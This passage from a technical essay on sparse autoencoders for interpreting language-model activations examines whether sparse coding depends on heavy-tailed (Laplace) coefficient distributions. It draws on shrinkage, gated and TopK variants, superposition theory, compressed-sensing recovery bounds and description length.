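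The theorem concerns all possible sparse inputs, so we cannot infer from it how large the gap is on the inputs that a language model produces. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on artificial data with known features, stronger encoders inferred the codes substantially better for little extra computation. On GPT-2 activations, encoders with an additional hidden layer could give more interpretable latents. This favours stronger encoders, but it does not fully answer Bricken and colleagues' worry that such encoders might find features the network itself cannot use. An SAE's output approximates the MAP estimate, and its errors depend on both the encoder and the prior.

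The derivation depends on independence as much as on the Laplace shape. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, credit Lubana and co-authors with showing that the SAE loss also implies independence between tokens. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product over tokens, and shuffling the tokens doesn't change the loss. In the vision model DINOv2, which divides an image into patches, Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of random patches from that image.

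One method keeps the L1 penalty but splits each image patch's code into a part that varies smoothly between neighbouring patches and a part that can differ sharply. It recovered known features better in 288 of 300 artificial settings, although the artificial data had the spatial structure that the method assumes. On DINOv2, its features matched visual concepts better, but its reconstructions were somewhat worse. Changing the independence assumption can therefore improve an SAE's features while keeping the L1 penalty that a Laplace prior implies.

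### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty determines which latents are active and also reduces the values of those that are. In the worked example, a readout of 1.0 became 0.8 even though there was no competing explanation for it. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it with a ratio that equals 1 when the reconstructions have the right overall size and falls below 1 when they are too small. Standard SAEs scored below 1, and stronger penalties made the shrinkage worse. Chaudhry and colleagues report that coefficients shrank by up to about 25 per cent on a small language model, Pythia 70M, when about 22 latents were active per token.

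Shrinkage is correct under the Laplace prior, although researchers usually describe it as a bias. Small coefficients are more common than large ones, so a readout of 1.0 is more likely to come from a smaller coefficient that noise has pushed up than from a larger one that noise has pushed down. With the values used above, the posterior mean of z is also about 0.80. Calling this a bias means rejecting the Laplace prior, or at least the scale that λ implies. Objecting to the scale is reasonable in practice, since researchers choose λ to get the sparsity they want.

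Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that scaling the coefficients back up after training does not fully solve the problem, because an SAE trained under the L1 penalty may also have learned slightly wrong directions.

### Separating presence from size

A Laplace distribution has one parameter, b, which determines both how often a coefficient is close to zero and how large it tends to be otherwise. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs handle these separately. Their designers justify them by sparsity and reconstruction error, but one could also treat each as a statistical model and work out what it assumes about the coefficients.

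A Gated SAE's encoder has two paths. One determines whether a latent is active, and the other estimates its size. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. Because the on-off step has no useful gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the positive part of the gate's value before that step. They also train these positive parts to reconstruct x through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the gate detects useful latents. The two paths share their directions and differ only in scale and bias, so the second path adds very few parameters.

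They tested the design on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs had a size ratio close to 1 and typically needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. To keep the comparison reasonably fair, each standard SAE had a dictionary 50 per cent larger, which compensated for the Gated SAE's extra training computation. Human raters, who did not know which SAE most of the latents came from, found the two kinds similarly interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

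With shared directions, the gated encoder is equivalent to JumpReLU, which returns its input unchanged above a threshold and zero below it. With a threshold of 0.2, a readout of 0.15 still becomes 0, but a readout of 1.0 stays at 1.0. JumpReLU also gives the optimal coefficient under an L0 penalty in the one-direction problem. The penalty adds a fixed amount μ to the loss for each active coefficient, so keeping a readout u lowers the loss only when u² is greater than μ, and shrinking it would not reduce the penalty. JumpReLU SAEs train with this kind of penalty.

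The corresponding prior has a spike at exactly zero and a flat spread of active values. Suppose that a feature is present with probability p and that its strength, when present, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and R. The same logarithm as before then gives

μ = 2s² log((1 − p)R / p)

With s² = 0.1, R = 10 and a feature present 1 per cent of the time, μ is about 1.4, and a readout has to exceed about 1.2 to count as active. Rarer features need stronger evidence. The spread cannot stay flat over an unlimited range, because μ grows with R. In *Learning sparse codes with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior*, Olshausen and Millman had earlier proposed a softer version for images, with a narrow Gaussian around zero for inactive coefficients and one or more wide Gaussians for active ones.

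Like the mostly-zero Gaussian coefficients discussed earlier, a coefficient with a spike at zero and a uniform distribution up to R is strongly super-Gaussian but not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Its kurtosis is about 178 at p = 0.01.

A TopK SAE, treated as a model of the data, assumes that every token contains exactly k features, that every set of k features is equally likely, and that the active features can have any size. The coefficients are no longer independent, because when k of them are active, the rest must be zero. It is hard to believe that every token contains the same number of features, but the assumption is convenient because k sets the sparsity directly.

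Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK SAEs reconstruct better than standard ones at the same sparsity, and that the advantage grows with the number of latents. Gated SAEs reconstructed about as well as TopK SAEs in their tests. Gao and colleagues also matched latents against simple token patterns, which accounted for more of a latent's activations under TopK. This suggests that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious weak activations.

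These results show that SAEs can do without the Laplace penalty and often work better without it, so the success of SAEs in general is poor evidence for a Laplace prior. They do not show that real coefficients are a mix of zeros and active values of any size. Removing shrinkage improves the reconstruction score almost automatically, because coefficients that are too small worsen the score whatever their true distribution.

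### Elastic nets and variational autoencoders

Chaudhry and colleagues kept an L1 penalty and tried to repair it. Their adaptive elastic net SAE minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ wᵢ|zᵢ| + λ₂‖z‖²

Each latent has its own weight wᵢ, which falls as the latent's average activation rises. This in effect gives each latent its own Laplace scale, much as Olshausen had suggested. Under the formula, highly active features receive smaller penalties, although one passage of the paper describes the penalties as larger. The added square term makes the best code less sensitive to small changes in x, so a simple encoder should learn it more easily. The term also changes the implied prior into the product of a Laplace and a Gaussian density, whose tails eventually fall off as fast as a Gaussian's.

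The elastic net was mainly meant to reduce dead latents, which never activate and, with a ReLU, receive no gradient that could revive them. On Pythia 70M, with about 32 latents active, it left 1.3 per cent of latents dead, against 13.9 per cent for TopK, but explained less of the variance (72 against 76 per cent). With about 16 active, it had more dead latents than TopK. On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 128 active, it cut dead latents from 80 to 39 per cent, but explained variance fell from 66 to 47 per cent.

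That is a serious drawback, and the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. None of the SAEs in it used the extra training loss that normally keeps TopK latents alive. Gao and colleagues did use one, and reported only 7 per cent dead latents in an SAE with 16 million latents. Chaudhry and colleagues had hoped the adaptive weights would eliminate shrinkage, but some remained. With about 128 latents active on Pythia, the elastic net scored 0.88 on their shrinkage measure, where higher is better, compared with 0.95 for TopK.

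*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) abandoned both the L1 penalty and the point estimate. It started from the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each latent instead of a single value. The decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training penalises the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A latent that carries no information can avoid the penalty by matching the prior exactly, in which case it sends pure noise to the decoder.

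In an ordinary VAE, the decoder learns to ignore such a latent permanently, so the same latents are switched off for every input. This is of little use if different inputs contain different features. In their method, VAEase, Lu and colleagues multiply each latent by 1 minus its standard deviation before it reaches the decoder. When a latent matches the prior, its standard deviation is 1 and the decoder receives zero. When it carries precise information, its standard deviation is close to 0 and its value passes through almost unchanged. The set of active latents can therefore vary from input to input, as in an SAE.

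They first tried it on artificial data from three separate four-dimensional subspaces, where the correct number of active latents is 4. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4. An SAE with an L1 penalty used 10, 11 and 8, and a TopK SAE used 10, 10 and 7 even though k was 4, because it did not settle on a consistent set of latents within each subspace. They then used about 2.1 million activation vectors, each with 512 coordinates, from a Pythia language model:

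| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents, even though its prior has no heavy tails. The logarithmic penalty, log(|z| + ε) with a small constant ε, corresponds to a prior with much heavier tails than the L1 penalty's. Here it used about 20 more active latents than L1 for a similar error, but on a second dataset, of text embeddings, it used about 6 fewer, so the heavier-tailed prior did not consistently increase sparsity. Lu and colleagues suspect that TopK did worse than VAEase because a fixed k cannot adapt to each input's complexity. They counted active latents but did not examine what any of them represented, so we don't know whether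 the sparser codes are also easier to interpret.

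## The case for sparse coding that does not rest on heavy tails

One can argue for sparse coding without measuring how activations are distributed. The argument usually starts from a premise about the world, that any one input contains only a few of the many things a network could recognise. Elhage and colleagues note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and that language models know about people as obscure as some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens.

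If the premise is right, feature coefficients will be super-Gaussian, but only because most of them are zero. A neuron that mixes rare features evenly looks nearly Gaussian, so a Gaussian-looking neuron would be no reason to give up on sparse coding. The argument still needs a link between rare things in the world and sparse codes inside a network.

### Why a network would overlap rare features

Elhage and colleagues' toy networks supply one such link. Each input is a list z of feature values. Every value is 0 with a fixed probability and is otherwise equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of coordinates, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

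- h = Wz
- ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a bias. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the best network does much the same as PCA. It gives one coordinate to each of the most important features and ignores the rest, no matter how rare the features are. With the ReLU, the network overlaps features once they are rare enough, as in the earlier example with five features in two coordinates. In a larger network with 20 features and 5 coordinates, the less important features overlapped first.

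The rarer features are, the less often they occur together. If 20 features are each present 30 per cent of the time, more than 99 per cent of inputs contain at least two of them, compared with fewer than 2 per cent if each is present 1 per cent of the time. When only one feature is present, all the other outputs should be zero, and the network can mostly keep them there even if the features' directions overlap. The ReLU removes negative interference without adding error, and a negative bias removes small amounts of positive interference. None of this requires heavy tails, and the feature strengths in these experiments never exceed 1.

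*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* works out how large the benefit can be in a similar network whose activation function raises its input to an odd power. The benefit here is the reduction in squared error compared with always outputting zero. Suppose the function is the cube, the network has M coordinates, and each feature is present with probability p. Without overlapping directions, the benefit is at most of order pM, about the same as storing M features perfectly. With overlap, it can be of order pM³, provided that p is no larger than 1/M³ and there are more than M³ features to store. Ten coordinates can then reduce the error about as much as a thousand could without overlap, up to constant factors. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

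The distribution of the non-zero values affects only the constants in these results. The proof requires all moments of that distribution to be finite, which rules out power-law tails, and one of the upper bounds applies only if the tails are at least as light as a Gaussian's. So heavy-tailed values aren't necessary for superposition to be useful.

The weakness of this argument is that the experimenters chose how sparse the features were. The toy networks show what training does with sparse features, but not whether a language model's features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with whether anyone can estimate how sparse a real model's features are. They do mention some indirect evidence from the image classifier InceptionV1, where more neurons in later layers each respond to several unrelated things. One would expect features in those layers to be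 more specific and therefore rarer. But they also point out that every neuron can respond to a mixture even when there are no more features than coordinates, because the features' directions may not line up with the neurons.

### When a sparse code is recoverable

If a network stores sparse features in superposition, recovering them means solving x = Dz with more unknowns than equations. Sparsity can make the solution unique. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k non-zero entries, produce the same x. Their difference v is a non-zero vector with at most 2k non-zero entries, and Dv = 0. If every set of 2k dictionary directions is linearly independent, no such v exists, so only one code with at most k non-zero entries can produce x.

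This guarantee does not depend on the sizes of the coefficients. Elhage and colleagues' pentagon has five directions in a plane, any two of which are linearly independent. If only one feature is present, the direction of x therefore identifies it, whether its strength is 0.1 or 100. But any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so if two features can be present together, x is no longer guaranteed to identify them.

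Knowing that a unique code exists doesn't help much if finding it means trying every combination of features. Compressed sensing solved this problem in the 2000s. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate the classical result. If at most k of N features are active, a constant times k log(N/k) coordinates are enough for a suitable dictionary to exist. With that dictionary, one can recover any code z with at most k active features exactly by choosing, among all the codes that reproduce x, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

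Using the L1 norm here does not require a Laplace prior. Minimizing it is a way to compute the sparsest code, whatever the non-zero values are. The table shows roughly how many coordinates the formula requires, using the natural logarithm and omitting the constant.

| Features (N) | Active at once (k) | k ln(N/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 65 | 387 |
| 25,000 | 150 | 767 |
| 25,000 | 500 | 1,956 |
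| 1,000,000 | 65 | 627 |

The first row uses the settings of a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2, the example in *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024). Its estimate of 387 is well below the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's activation vectors. Having forty times as many features would make recovery only moderately harder, but having eight times as many active at once would put it out of reach. But a constant factor of 2 would raise the estimate to 774, just above 768. Also, the counts of 65 active features and 25,000 total features describe the SAE, while the guarantee depends on the network's own features, which nobody has counted.

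Elhage and colleagues use the same kind of bound to put an upper limit on superposition. If each feature is present with probability p, then k is about pN, and the limit is roughly 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per coordinate. That is about 22 when features are present 1 per cent of the time and about 145 when they are present 0.1 per cent of the time, again up to a constant.

The theorem concerns codes with exact zeros, so it doesn't directly cover Laplace-distributed coefficients, which are never exactly zero. It also assumes no noise. With noise, a weak feature may be impossible to distinguish from an absent one, so the distribution of feature strengths starts to matter.

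Another difficulty is that the favourable numbers in the table are for L1 minimisation, an iterative search that is more powerful than the decoder most SAEs use. An SAE's encoder, or the network's next layer, reads each feature with a single weighted sum. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of coordinates needed to read features this way grows roughly with k² instead of k, and that adding a bias and an activation function does not significantly help. The number grows faster because k active features can all interfere in the same direction. To keep their total interference below some tolerance ε, each feature's overlap with the readout must be below about ε/k. Random directions in M dimensions overlap by about 1/√M, so M must be at least of order k²/ε². This is a worst case, and on a typical input, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

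### When nobody knows the dictionary

Compressed sensing also takes D as given. In its original applications this is reasonable, because an engineer designs the measurements. In interpretability, D is most of what researchers want to find out. Klindt and colleagues call the assumption of a known projection "unrealistic" and turn to sparse coding, which learns D along with the codes.

Klindt and colleagues reach this step from the earlier identifiability result that training a classifier can make its representation linear in the variables behind the data. They reason that if the representation is linear and the variables are sparse, sparse coding should recover the variables up to their order and scale. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind the two parts of this argument don't quite match. The identifiability theorem assumes as many coordinates as variables, while superposition means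 having fewer coordinates. Theories of this type also often assume dense variables that lie on a sphere, while compressed sensing needs sparse ones. So although there are separate proofs that some networks are linear and that sparse variables are recoverable, no proof yet covers a network with sparse features in superposition.

Since the true variables are unknown, Klindt and colleagues suggest judging the learned codes by how well people understand them. One study they review, by Murphy and co-authors, found that precision on an interpretability task for word vectors rose from 46 per cent with a standard matrix factorisation to 92 per cent with a sparse, non-negative one. This is a good reason to use sparse codes, but it doesn't establish that the underlying features are sparse, and the ban on negative values may account for part of the gain.

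Artificial data allow a more direct test because the experimenter knows which features the data contain. In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated 512 random directions, one for each feature, in a 256-dimensional space. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about five of these directions on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and the probabilities of different features were correlated. The researchers trained a simple SAE on these vectors with an L1 penalty. They scored it by matching each true direction to the most similar learned direction and averaging the similarities.

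The SAE recovered almost all of the true directions over a nearly tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. This matters for the argument about tails because the SAE's loss corresponds to a Laplace prior, but the non-zero strengths followed a uniform distribution. When the penalty was too weak, however, the SAE could reconstruct the vectors well while learning the wrong directions.

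The test was also easy. With 5 of 512 features active, k ln(N/k) is only about 23, against 256 available coordinates. When the same researchers turned to a language model with 31 million parameters, they no longer had true directions to compare with, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes with each other. The average similarity never exceeded about 0.4, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They suspected that the activations were noisier than the artificial data or that they had trained on too few activations. Another possibility is that the activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions.

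Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the strongest theoretical answer to the problem of the unknown dictionary. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a well-behaved dictionary, one whose sparse codes remain clearly distinguishable, and that the inputs are varied enough to activate every combination of K features. Under these conditions, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all the vectors with fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary can describe them all only if it uses at least twice as many features on some input.

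Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the pair. The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes the combined word plus another for "without the pavement". Separate words are more efficient as soon as the tree and the pavement also occur separately.

The condition about combinations is demanding. With 25,000 features and K = 65 there are about 10¹⁹⁵ combinations, and many of them are impossible. For example, a text cannot be both entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case. Peng and colleagues relax this condition in another theorem, where they prove that an SAE with too few latents still approximately recovers the most common features. That theorem requires only that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. They also have a version for hierarchies, where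 one feature, such as "bird", always occurs with another, such as "animal". All of these results still assume that the features are linear and sparse.

### Sparse codes as short descriptions

Ayonrinde and colleagues give a reason for preferring sparse codes that doesn't require a true dictionary at all. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to somebody else, and they prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each vector, so with enough vectors the cost of the decoder becomes negligible. For each active latent, the sender has to say which one it is and how large its value is. With N latents, k of them active, and B bits for each value, the cost per token is at most about

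k × (B + log₂ N)

For the GPT-2 SAE, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is sent. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this, although their formula gives about 2,006. With either figure, the moderately sparse code is the shortest of the three.

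Most of the SAE's saving over the raw coordinates comes from allowing some error. The SAE reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance, whereas the raw coordinates lose nothing, and Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. By a standard result of information theory, 768 Gaussian numbers with no sparse structure need only about 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1,473 bits, if one tolerates a 7 per cent error. They need fewer still if some directions carry more variance than others. The SAE's figure could also fall, to about 1,100 bits, because the receiver doesn't need to know the order of the 65 latents. The two figures are so close that the saving is poor evidence that GPT-2's features are sparse.

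Description length is more useful for deciding how sparse a code should be. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. SAEs with few latents, many of them active, learned small fragments of digits, while those with very many latents, few of them active, learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. SAEs in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

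The sparsest code isn't always the shortest. For example, suppose two independent features are each present 10 per cent of the time. An SAE could have one latent for each feature, or it could have three latents that are never active together, one for both features and one for each feature alone. The second option is sparser, with 0.19 latents active on average instead of 0.20, but it takes 0.954 bits per input to send instead of 0.938. If the two features nearly always occurred together, the combined latent would save bits.

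On this approach, the distribution of the coefficients matters again, because it determines how many bits it takes to send them. Heavy tails alone reduce that number very little. At fine precision, a Laplace-distributed coefficient takes about 0.1 bits less than a Gaussian one with the same variance. With the 7-bit values above, a coefficient that is zero 99 per cent of the time takes about 0.15 bits on average instead of 7, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the zeros.

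A short description can be unintelligible, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. Description length is then a criterion for choosing among codes that meet this requirement. It does not show that the network itself computes with the parts that the chosen code describes.

### What evidence would have to take the place of heavy tails

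This argument for sparse coding doesn't depend on kurtosis, but it does require evidence that few features are active on each token, and few enough given the number of coordinates. The number of active latents in an SAE can't show this by itself, because researchers set it, either directly or through the sparsity penalty. It is informative only together with the reconstruction error, which, unlike in the theory, is substantial in trained networks. In the GPT-2 example, 65 latents leave 7 per cent of the variance unexplained, and this remainder could be noise, many weak features, or nonlinear structure.

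The learned directions also have to be more than a product of one training run, and the evidence on this has mostly been discouraging. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features, and a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Klindt and colleagues suggest that weak encoders and imperfect training might be the cause. Peng and colleagues argue that some of this variation is compatible with a single true dictionary, because an SAE with too few latents can recover only the features most common in its training data. They derived predictions that could have failed and tested them on two large models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

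If small SAEs learn the most common features, larger ones should learn them too. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share the features that are common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent of their features matched, while for PCA usually none did, and at most 15 per cent. A broad feature that disappears when it splits should return once the SAE is large enough to hold both it and its narrower versions. In three hierarchies, including one of places and one of species, SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents performed best at every level, and some broad features disappeared and then returned.

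This is much better agreement than the 2022 experiment found, and it would be hard to explain if SAE features were arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the features are sparse, because all of these SAEs are trained to produce sparse codes, which might lead them to the same directions in any data with enough regularity. PCA has no such objective, so comparing against it doesn't rule this out. A stricter comparison would use SAEs trained on artificial vectors with the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no sparse features. If sparse features explain the agreement, most of it should disappear in SAEs trained on the artificial vectors.

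## Whether a heavy-tailed distribution yields sparse vectors

Even if feature coefficients are heavy-tailed, a single token's coefficients may be far from sparse. Laplace-distributed coefficients are almost never zero, so a sparse code can approximate them well only if a small share of them accounts for most of the vector's length. In *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) worked out which distributions meet this condition when the coefficients are drawn independently, and found that the Laplace distribution does not.

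### How much the largest coefficients hold

The best k-term approximation of a vector z with N coefficients keeps the k largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. No vector with only k non-zero entries is closer to z. The relative best-k-term error is the length of the discarded part divided by the length of z, and its square is the share of the squared length that is lost. A vector is compressible if this share is close to zero for some k much smaller than N.

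When N is large and the draws are independent, the share depends only on the distribution and on the fraction kept, κ = k/N. For a Laplace distribution with scale 1, |z| exceeds t with probability exp(−t), so keeping the largest fraction κ means keeping everything above t = ln(1/κ). The values below t contribute 2 − (2 + 2t + t²)exp(−t) to the mean square, which is 2 in total. Dividing one by the other gives the formula of Gribonval and colleagues:

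share left = 1 − κ(1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ ln²(1/κ))

For κ = 0.1 the bracket is about 5.95, so keeping only the largest tenth of the coefficients loses about 40 per cent of the squared length. The table compares this with the results for a Gaussian and for coefficients that are non-zero only 1 per cent of the time.

| Largest fraction kept | Left out, Gaussian | Left out, Laplace | Left out, 1% non-zero |
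|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% | 0% |
| 5% | 72% | 58% | 0% |
| 10% | 56% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% | 35% | 22% | 0% |
| 50% | 7% | 3% | 0% |

The Laplace column is much closer to the Gaussian one than to the sparse one. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) keep far smaller fractions than those in the table. The GPT-2 SAE discussed earlier uses about 65 of 25,000 latents, or 0.26 per cent, and keeping only the largest 0.26 per cent of Laplace coefficients would leave out 94 per cent of the squared norm.

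Comparing Euclidean lengths shows the same thing. If a vector has 10,000 coefficients with an average absolute value of 1, its length is 100 when they are all the same size and 10,000 when only one is nonzero. When the coefficients are independent Laplace draws, the length is about 141. Gribonval and colleagues describe such vectors as relatively flat and therefore "in some sense, the worst for compressed sensing problems".

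Kurtosis is a poor guide to any of this:

| Distribution | Kurtosis | Left out after keeping the largest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 56% |
| Student's t, six degrees of freedom | 6 | 46% |
| Laplace | 6 | 40% |
| Zero half the time, otherwise Gaussian | 6 | 35% |
| Zero 90% of the time, otherwise Gaussian | 30 | 0% |
| Density 2\|z\|/(z² + 1)³ | infinite | 47% |

The distribution in the last row is a counterexample that Gribonval and colleagues constructed for a different purpose. Its tails are heavy enough to make the kurtosis infinite, but it produces few values near zero. Most coefficients are therefore moderate in size, and a vector drawn from it is less compressible than one drawn from a Laplace distribution.

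A low kurtosis would rule out a good sparse approximation if it could be measured on the coefficients themselves, but a high kurtosis does not show that one exists. If the coefficients are independent and have zero mean, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the fraction κ with the largest magnitudes can hold at most a share √(kurtosis × κ) of the squared length. For 0.26 per cent of the coefficients to hold 90 per cent of the squared length, the kurtosis must therefore be at least 312.

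### Recovery and the moment rules

Gribonval and colleagues also asked when a sparse method can recover z from x = Dz. They compared two methods in a setting with no noise, where the entries of D are random Gaussian numbers and x has M coordinates, fewer than the N coefficients of z.

The first is ordinary least squares, which picks the shortest z that reproduces x. It normally makes every coefficient non-zero, and on average its squared error is a share 1 − M/N of the squared length of z, whatever z is. The second is an idealised sparse method, the oracle, which receives the positions of the k largest coefficients for free and only has to estimate their values. Its average error is approximately

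(share left after keeping the k largest) / (1 − k/M)

Raising k reduces the numerator but makes the estimates less stable, because the discarded coefficients disturb them more. The oracle also uses the best possible k.

The first rule says that for any distribution with a density and a finite fourth moment, there is a ratio M/N below which least squares is more accurate than the oracle. For the Laplace distribution this ratio is about 0.15, so least squares is more accurate when there are more than about seven times as many features as coordinates. The GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 latents for 768 coordinates, a ratio of 0.03. At that ratio least squares also fails, because its squared error would be 97 per cent of the coefficient vector's squared length. If GPT-2 had 25,000 features with independent Laplace coefficients and random directions, neither method could recover the coefficients.

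Real sparse methods do worse than the oracle because they have to find the positions. In simulations with 5,000 Laplace vectors of 256 coefficients, L1 minimisation beat least squares only when the ratio of coordinates to coefficients, M/N, was above about 0.65. To reduce the squared error to 10 per cent, even the oracle needed a ratio above 0.7, and to reduce it to 1 per cent, it needed more than 0.9.

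The standard guarantee for L1 minimisation is too weak to be useful for Laplace coefficients. It bounds the sum of the absolute errors by a constant times the sum of the absolute values left out by the best k-term approximation. The constant is at least 2, and it is finite only if k is at most about 18 per cent of N. Keeping the largest 18 per cent of Laplace coefficients still leaves out 51 per cent of the sum of absolute values, so the bound exceeds the whole sum, and even an estimate that sets every coefficient to zero satisfies it.

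The second rule gives the opposite result. If the coefficients have infinite variance, as with a Cauchy distribution, the relative error of L1 minimisation goes to zero as N grows, for any fixed ratio M/N. The few largest squared coefficients dominate the sum of squares, so keeping any fixed fraction of the coefficients eventually captures practically all of the vector's length.

Neither rule covers distributions with a finite variance and an infinite fourth moment, and their behaviour varies. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the oracle beats least squares at low ratios. For the density in the last row of the table above, the two perform exactly the same at every ratio. Gribonval and colleagues conclude that the probability near zero matters as well as the tail for these distributions, but they could not say exactly how.

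Despite the first rule, a distribution with a finite fourth moment can still yield sparse vectors. For example, a coefficient that is zero 99 per cent of the time and Gaussian otherwise has a finite fourth moment and gives perfectly sparse vectors. The theorem excludes this case because a distribution with a spike at exactly zero has no density, but it does apply if a narrow Gaussian replaces the spike. Suppose that 99 per cent of the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 1 per cent have a standard deviation of 1. At M/N = 0.03, the oracle can then reduce the squared error to about 1.5 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for least squares. Least squares does have the lower error at small enough ratios, as the theorem requires, but only below 0.2 per cent. A finite fourth moment is therefore only a weak objection to sparse coding in general. The objection to the Laplace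 distribution is stronger because its critical ratio is high enough to include the dictionaries used in practice.

### The same images, two verdicts

The moment rules depend on the extreme tail, which is the hardest part of a distribution to measure. Gribonval and colleagues illustrate this with photographs. They took patches from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels, described them with wavelets (small localised waves, broadly similar to Field's filters), and compared the sorted coefficients with three candidate distributions.

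One candidate was a generalised Gaussian with density proportional to exp(−c|z|^0.7), which has heavier tails than the Laplace distribution but a finite fourth moment. It fitted the 8-by-8 patches well. If it were correct, sparse methods would be worth using to recover an image from random measurements only when there were at least 4 per cent as many measurements as pixels. The other two candidates were a Student's t and a generalised Pareto distribution, whose densities fall off roughly as |z|^−2.67, so their variance is infinite. If either were correct, an arbitrarily small percentage would be enough for large enough images.

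The generalised Gaussian's fit worsened quickly as patches grew larger, although it still described the small coefficients rather well. The authors warn that this could mislead anyone predicting compressibility from a histogram, since small coefficients make up most of a histogram. Their evidence for infinite variance is not strong, because they tuned the two power-law fits by hand and nearby wavelet coefficients are correlated. But the warning applies equally to neural networks. A curve that fits the bulk of the activations, such as the logistic, may be a poor guide to the few largest values, which determine whether a sparse code could work.

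### From random measurements to learned dictionaries

The theorems assume random directions, but nobody expects a trained network's feature directions to be random. For example, a network could use nearly perpendicular directions for features that often occur together. It is unclear whether the theorems' negative result for Laplace coefficients would still hold in that case.

A different dictionary could change which method wins, but it would not make recovery possible. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variances, least squares recovers on average a share M/N of their squared length, where M is the number of coordinates and N the number of coefficients. This holds for any dictionary whose directions span the space. The limit on sparse methods does not depend on the dictionary at all, because the share missed by the best k-term approximation depends only on the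 coefficients. A code that uses up to 768 of 25,000 Laplace coefficients, one for every coordinate, still misses at least 68 per cent of the squared length, and with 65 coefficients it misses at least 94 per cent.

When 25,000 features with Laplace-distributed coefficients have random directions in 768 dimensions, reading one feature along its own direction picks up interference from all the others. The standard deviation of this interference is about 5.7 times that of the feature's own coefficient. On an average token, only about eight of the 25,000 coefficients are larger in magnitude than the interference's standard deviation. If instead 65 features are active and the rest are exactly zero, the standard deviation of the interference is only about 0.3 times that of an active coefficient.

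These calculations are about recovering z. An SAE can reproduce x without recovering z, so a good reconstruction does not rule out Laplace coefficients. If the coefficients are Laplace, however, the latents would not correspond to the features.

The assumption of independent draws is harder to replace. The formula describes how coefficient sizes vary within one vector, while interpretability researchers usually measure how one coefficient varies across tokens. If all coefficients are independent and have the same distribution, the two are interchangeable. Otherwise, either distribution can be heavy-tailed when the other is not.

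A vector can be incompressible even if each of its coefficients is heavy-tailed across tokens. Suppose each token's vector consists of independent Gaussian coefficients, all multiplied by one random scale factor drawn for that token. With a suitable distribution of scale factors, every coefficient follows an exact Laplace distribution across tokens. But within any one token the coefficients are still Gaussian apart from their overall scale, so keeping the largest tenth leaves out 56 per cent of the squared length, compared with 40 per cent for independent Laplace coefficients. A heavier-tailed distribution of scale factors can make the kurtosis arbitrarily large without changing the 56 per cent.

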